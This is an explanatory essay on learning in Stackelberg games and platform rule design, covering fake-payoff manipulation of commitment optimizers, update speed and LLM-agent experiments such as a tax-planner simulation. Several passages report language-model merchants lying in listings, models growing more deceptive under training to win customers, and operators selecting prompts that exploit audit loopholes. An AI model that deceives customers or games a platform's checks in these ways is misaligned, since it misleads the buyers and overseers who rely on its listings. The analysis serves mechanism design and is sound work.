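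Pricing theorists have long faced a similar problem. Suppose a platform charges merchants a monthly fee, and membership is worth 8 to half of them and 3 to the rest. A fixed fee of 8 brings in 4 per merchant on average, and a fixed fee of 3 brings in 3. If the platform instead charges 8 first and offers 3 to anyone who refuses, a patient merchant who values membership at 8 will refuse once and save 5 every month afterward. Everyone ends up paying 3, so the platform earns less than if it had kept the fee at 8 and ignored refusals.

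Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call the general result the No Learning Theorem. If a buyer is patient and strategic, and their value for the good never changes, no pricing plan that responds to past purchases beats the best fixed price. They also show that pricing is unusual, because in Stackelberg games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a leader can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of follower types grows, even if the follower is fully strategic.

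In Albert and colleagues' model, the leader has to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. Without that commitment, economists expect a *ratchet effect*, in which workers hold back because good results this year would bring a harder target next year. A merchant might similarly hide how cheaply it can check its own listings if it expects the platform to respond with stricter standards. Albert and colleagues also measure the leader's average payoff, in contrast to earlier work in which the leader prepared for the worst case and a fixed rule was the best choice. A marketplace also differs from a random game. A platform's fee is a price, so the pessimistic theorem may apply to it directly.

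### A consistent false front

The merchant that stayed honest during the search eventually revealed its dishonesty by lying. A more careful follower can choose false payoffs and always act as if they were real. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's small game, for example, the leader plays Up 49 percent of the time and Down otherwise. The follower responds with Right, which gives it 0 against Up and 1 against Down, and the leader gets 2.49 on average.

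Now the follower pretends that Up and Right together would give it −99 instead of 0. A leader who believes this can play Up at most about 1 percent of the time and still get the response it wants. The follower's true payoff rises from 0.51 to 0.99, and the leader's falls from 2.49 to 2.01. The follower always plays Right, as its false payoffs predict, so its behavior doesn't look suspicious.

In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023), the follower initially knows nothing about the leader's payoffs. It reports different false payoffs and observes which commitments the leader makes in response. Chen and colleagues prove that the follower can find its most profitable lie using polynomial time and queries, meaning that the effort grows manageably with the size of the game. They suggest that on an online platform, a follower could use many cheap accounts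 so that the queries appear to come from different customers. An operator could easily create such accounts for AI agents unless entry fees or deposits made each one expensive.

An earlier theorem that Chen and colleagues build on shows that the follower can't use false payoffs to push the leader below its guaranteed payoff. In the audit game, that payoff is −1. If the merchant always lies, the platform can get that much only by auditing everything, which leaves the merchant at −8. So the merchant can't do better than 0, and false payoffs gain it nothing. In other games, the leader may lose the whole benefit of moving first. Designing the best defense is NP-hard.

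Chen and colleagues also model a somewhat naive leader, which accepts every report and never considers that the accounts might belong together. When the leader has several equally good commitments, their proof lets the follower specify which equilibrium it is asking about. They leave open what happens when the follower can't specify this.

### Reacting slowly on purpose

A platform can make steering less profitable by responding more slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) turns this into a general method in which the leader collects feedback in batches or acts on it after a delay. The leader's learning algorithm must also tolerate some misleading feedback, because a short delay doesn't remove every reason for agents to mislead.

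In the monthly fee example, the platform could charge 7 and lower the fee to 3 for merchants that stay away long enough. A merchant that values membership at 8 would give up 1 for each month it stays away and gain an extra 4 each month afterward. If it values next month's money at 90 percent of this month's, a delay of 16 months is enough to make it pay 7 rather than wait. For a less patient merchant, with a figure of 70 percent, five months is enough. The method therefore works best when the platform is more patient than the merchants, as Albert and colleagues point out. However, merchants that really do value membership at 3 are also kept out until the delay is over.

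### How an operator learns

A language model that does not respond to the audit rate within a single conversation may still behave differently next month. Even if the model does not understand the rule, its operator can rewrite the prompt, train it on the money its listings earn, or switch to another model.

Suppose an operator tries both the eager prompt from earlier, which produces lies in 60 percent of listings, and the careful one, which produces them in 5 percent, and keeps whichever earns more. The careful prompt earns more on average at any audit rate above 0.2. But earnings vary a lot between listings, because a lie either gains 2 or loses 8. The table shows how many listings the operator needs with each prompt before the expected difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck.

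| Audit rate | Advantage of the careful prompt, per listing | Listings needed with each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.055 | about 14,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | about 650 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | about 28 |

At the textbook rate, most operators would never notice that lying loses money. A wider margin therefore helps when operators learn by trial and error, as it did with noisy merchants. If the margin is wide enough, selecting among prompts can produce something close to a best response.

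Training on rewards similarly makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well. If an operator scores each listing by its first week of sales and the platform's penalty arrives ten weeks later, a lie scores 2 at any audit rate, so training will make the model lie more. El and Zou's models became more deceptive in this way when they were optimized to win customers. A platform that wants operators to train honest merchants should therefore deliver its penalties quickly and say which listing each one is for.

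Operators find loopholes by the same process. Suppose a vague claim such as "professional grade" earns an extra 0.5 and auditors never count it as a lie. That gain is steady, so an operator would notice it after a few listings, long before its earnings showed that outright lies lose money at an audit rate of 0.21. Yang and colleagues' merchants were clumsy when their prompt told them to stay just under the complaint tolerance, but an operator that tries a hundred prompts and keeps the most profitable one doesn't need a model that understands the loophole.

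There seems to be no direct evidence on this kind of adaptation. The experiments with language-model merchants kept each merchant's model and basic instructions fixed, so they show how the model responds to a rule before its operator reacts.

### The slower side leads

A Stackelberg leader moves first, but when both sides keep revising their choices, it isn't obvious which side is the leader. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that it is the side that revises less often. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people try to game, such as a credit score that applicants raise by opening extra cards.

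If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers will study it and write emails that get through, so the filter leads and the spammers respond. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a spammer gains little by beating the current version. The spammer now leads, and does better by choosing emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted to them. Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logging back on.

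Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a decision-maker that updates much more slowly than the agents ends up at the equilibrium where it leads, while one that updates much faster ends up at the equilibrium where the agents lead. In their model, the agents adjust gradually by a no-regret method instead of finding the best response at once.

The difference is large in the audit game. Suppose the platform resets its audit rate every night to whatever is best against recent listings. It audits no listings if merchants lie less than 20 percent of the time, and all of them if merchants lie more. A merchant that changes its behavior once a month will settle on lying just under 20 percent of the time.

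| Who updates more slowly | What happens | Merchant gets | Platform gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | audits just over 20%, merchant is honest | 0 | about −0.2 |
| Merchant | merchant lies 19% of the time, platform never audits | 0.38 | −0.95 |

The second row has the same payoffs as the earlier example where the merchant committed first through a smart contract. Here the merchant needs no contract, because the platform reacts so quickly that the merchant becomes the leader. A platform that automatically reallocates its audits every night could make this mistake while believing it had become more responsive to fraud.

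Leading isn't always better, though. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and the agents want only a high score, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the agents lead. So a platform should work out whether leading or following suits its game before it chooses how often to update.

Slow updating also gives the platform better data. In *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024), a leader that learns while the follower is still experimenting can draw the wrong conclusion and stick with it, so its average loss never shrinks to zero. For example, a platform might raise its audit rate to 0.5 while operators are testing the eager and careful prompts equally often. It would see lies in about a third of listings and might conclude that audits don't deter anyone.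 If it waited until the operators settled on the careful prompt, it would see lies in 5 percent. The paper's remedy is to ignore early results until the follower has partly settled.

This makes the search by halving much slower than it looked. If operators need a month to adapt to each new rate, seven trials take seven months, and by then some operators will have switched models.

One way to save time is to train the leader against simulated followers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues build the followers' entire learning process into the leader's training environment. The leader tries a rule and receives its score only after the followers have adapted to it. In one application, a platform that can't see sellers' costs decides which sellers to display while their pricing programs learn by trial and error. The learned display rule gave consumers 8.4 percent more surplus than the best fixed price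 cap. However, the rule is tuned to a specified way of learning, so it may not carry over to operators that learn differently.

### A tax planner and a hundred workers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of update speed with language models on both sides. A planner sets income tax rates for 100 simulated workers, who decide how many hours to work. The planner and workers all run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The workers' skills match the distribution of American incomes, and the tax revenue goes back to everyone in equal shares. At the start of each "tax year", the planner can move the rate in each tax bracket by up to 20 percentage points. It aims to maximize total welfare, with more weight on people with low incomes.

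The researchers varied the number of steps in a tax year, where a step is one round of decisions by the workers. The number of tax years in the table is the total number of steps divided by the number of steps per year.

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Tax years, roughly | Welfare, as a share of the reference optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
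| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Karten and colleagues conclude that short years leave the workers too little time to adapt. This fits their finding that the workers' utility stopped changing systematically about 120 steps after a new tax schedule. But the runs with short years also had far fewer steps in total, so the comparison can't separate the effect of shorter years from the effect of shorter runs. Nobody knows how well a planner with 8-step years would have done over 6,000 steps, which would have given it 750 chances to revise its taxes.

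The number of tax years makes this flaw somewhat less serious. The planner did much worse with 8-step years than with 64-step years, even though it had slightly more chances to revise its taxes. Too few revisions therefore can't explain the difference, although the workers also had less total time to learn with 8-step years. For a given number of rule changes, more time between them seems to help. But a platform with a fixed amount of time has to choose between making more changes and leaving more time between them, and the experiment doesn't show which balance is best.

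These workers also had more help than most followers would. In one sample prompt, a worker reads that cutting its hours lowered its utility and that it therefore needs to work more. Like the note that told merchants to reverse their last change, this gives the model the right response, so it doesn't have to work one out. The planner also had help, because its prompt listed the best tax rates so far. When the researchers removed the sentence telling it to settle on a successful schedule, welfare fell from 84.9 to 63.0 percent of the optimum, about as much as it fell when they cut the tax year from 64 steps to 8.

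The reference optimum is uncertain because Karten and colleagues found their benchmark tax schedules by changing the planner's own solution, so they could have missed a much better schedule that looked quite different. Larger models came closer to the reference, with 97.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.2 percent for GPT-4o. The researchers describe this as a swap of the model used in the simulation, which would have changed the planner and the workers together, so the result doesn't show whether the gain came from better rules or better responses.

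### Learning a rule from a model of the follower

A platform can also use past data to predict how a follower will respond, then optimize its rule against that prediction. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, by Baoxun Wang of the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses this approach to reduce computing costs. A controller sets a quality target and a subsidy that lowers the apparent price of resources for the program carrying out the task. That program then chooses how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed a prompt to write and how many tools to use.

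Under the framework's stability theorem, a small change in the controller's signal causes only a small change in the follower's response. The theorem assumes that the follower's payoff has a single smooth peak, curved sharply enough that the best response can't jump. A rational merchant in the audit game violates this assumption because its best response jumps from lying to honesty at an audit rate of 0.2. Wang acknowledges that he did not verify the conditions for the follower in his experiments. That follower learned from examples labeled by rules of thumb, so it is not guaranteed to play a best response.

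The predictions Wang used for training were also poor. His simulator predicted an average of 827 tokens (the word fragments that providers count to measure use) where the real system used 347, and its quality scores were almost uncorrelated with the real ones. One version of the controller led to extreme choices about 80 percent of the time. Wang fixed this by forcing every choice into a range that had worked in tests with the real system. The repaired controller used 17.4 percent fewer tokens than a cautious fixed rule, with no statistically significant change in quality. But Wang tested each policy for only 60 turns, and another language model judged the quality.

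Wang also assumes that the follower's behavior stays the same while the controller collects data and optimizes, but warns that a new model or revised prompt template can break this assumption. An operator may make both changes in an afternoon, and the platform would then have to measure the follower's responses again.
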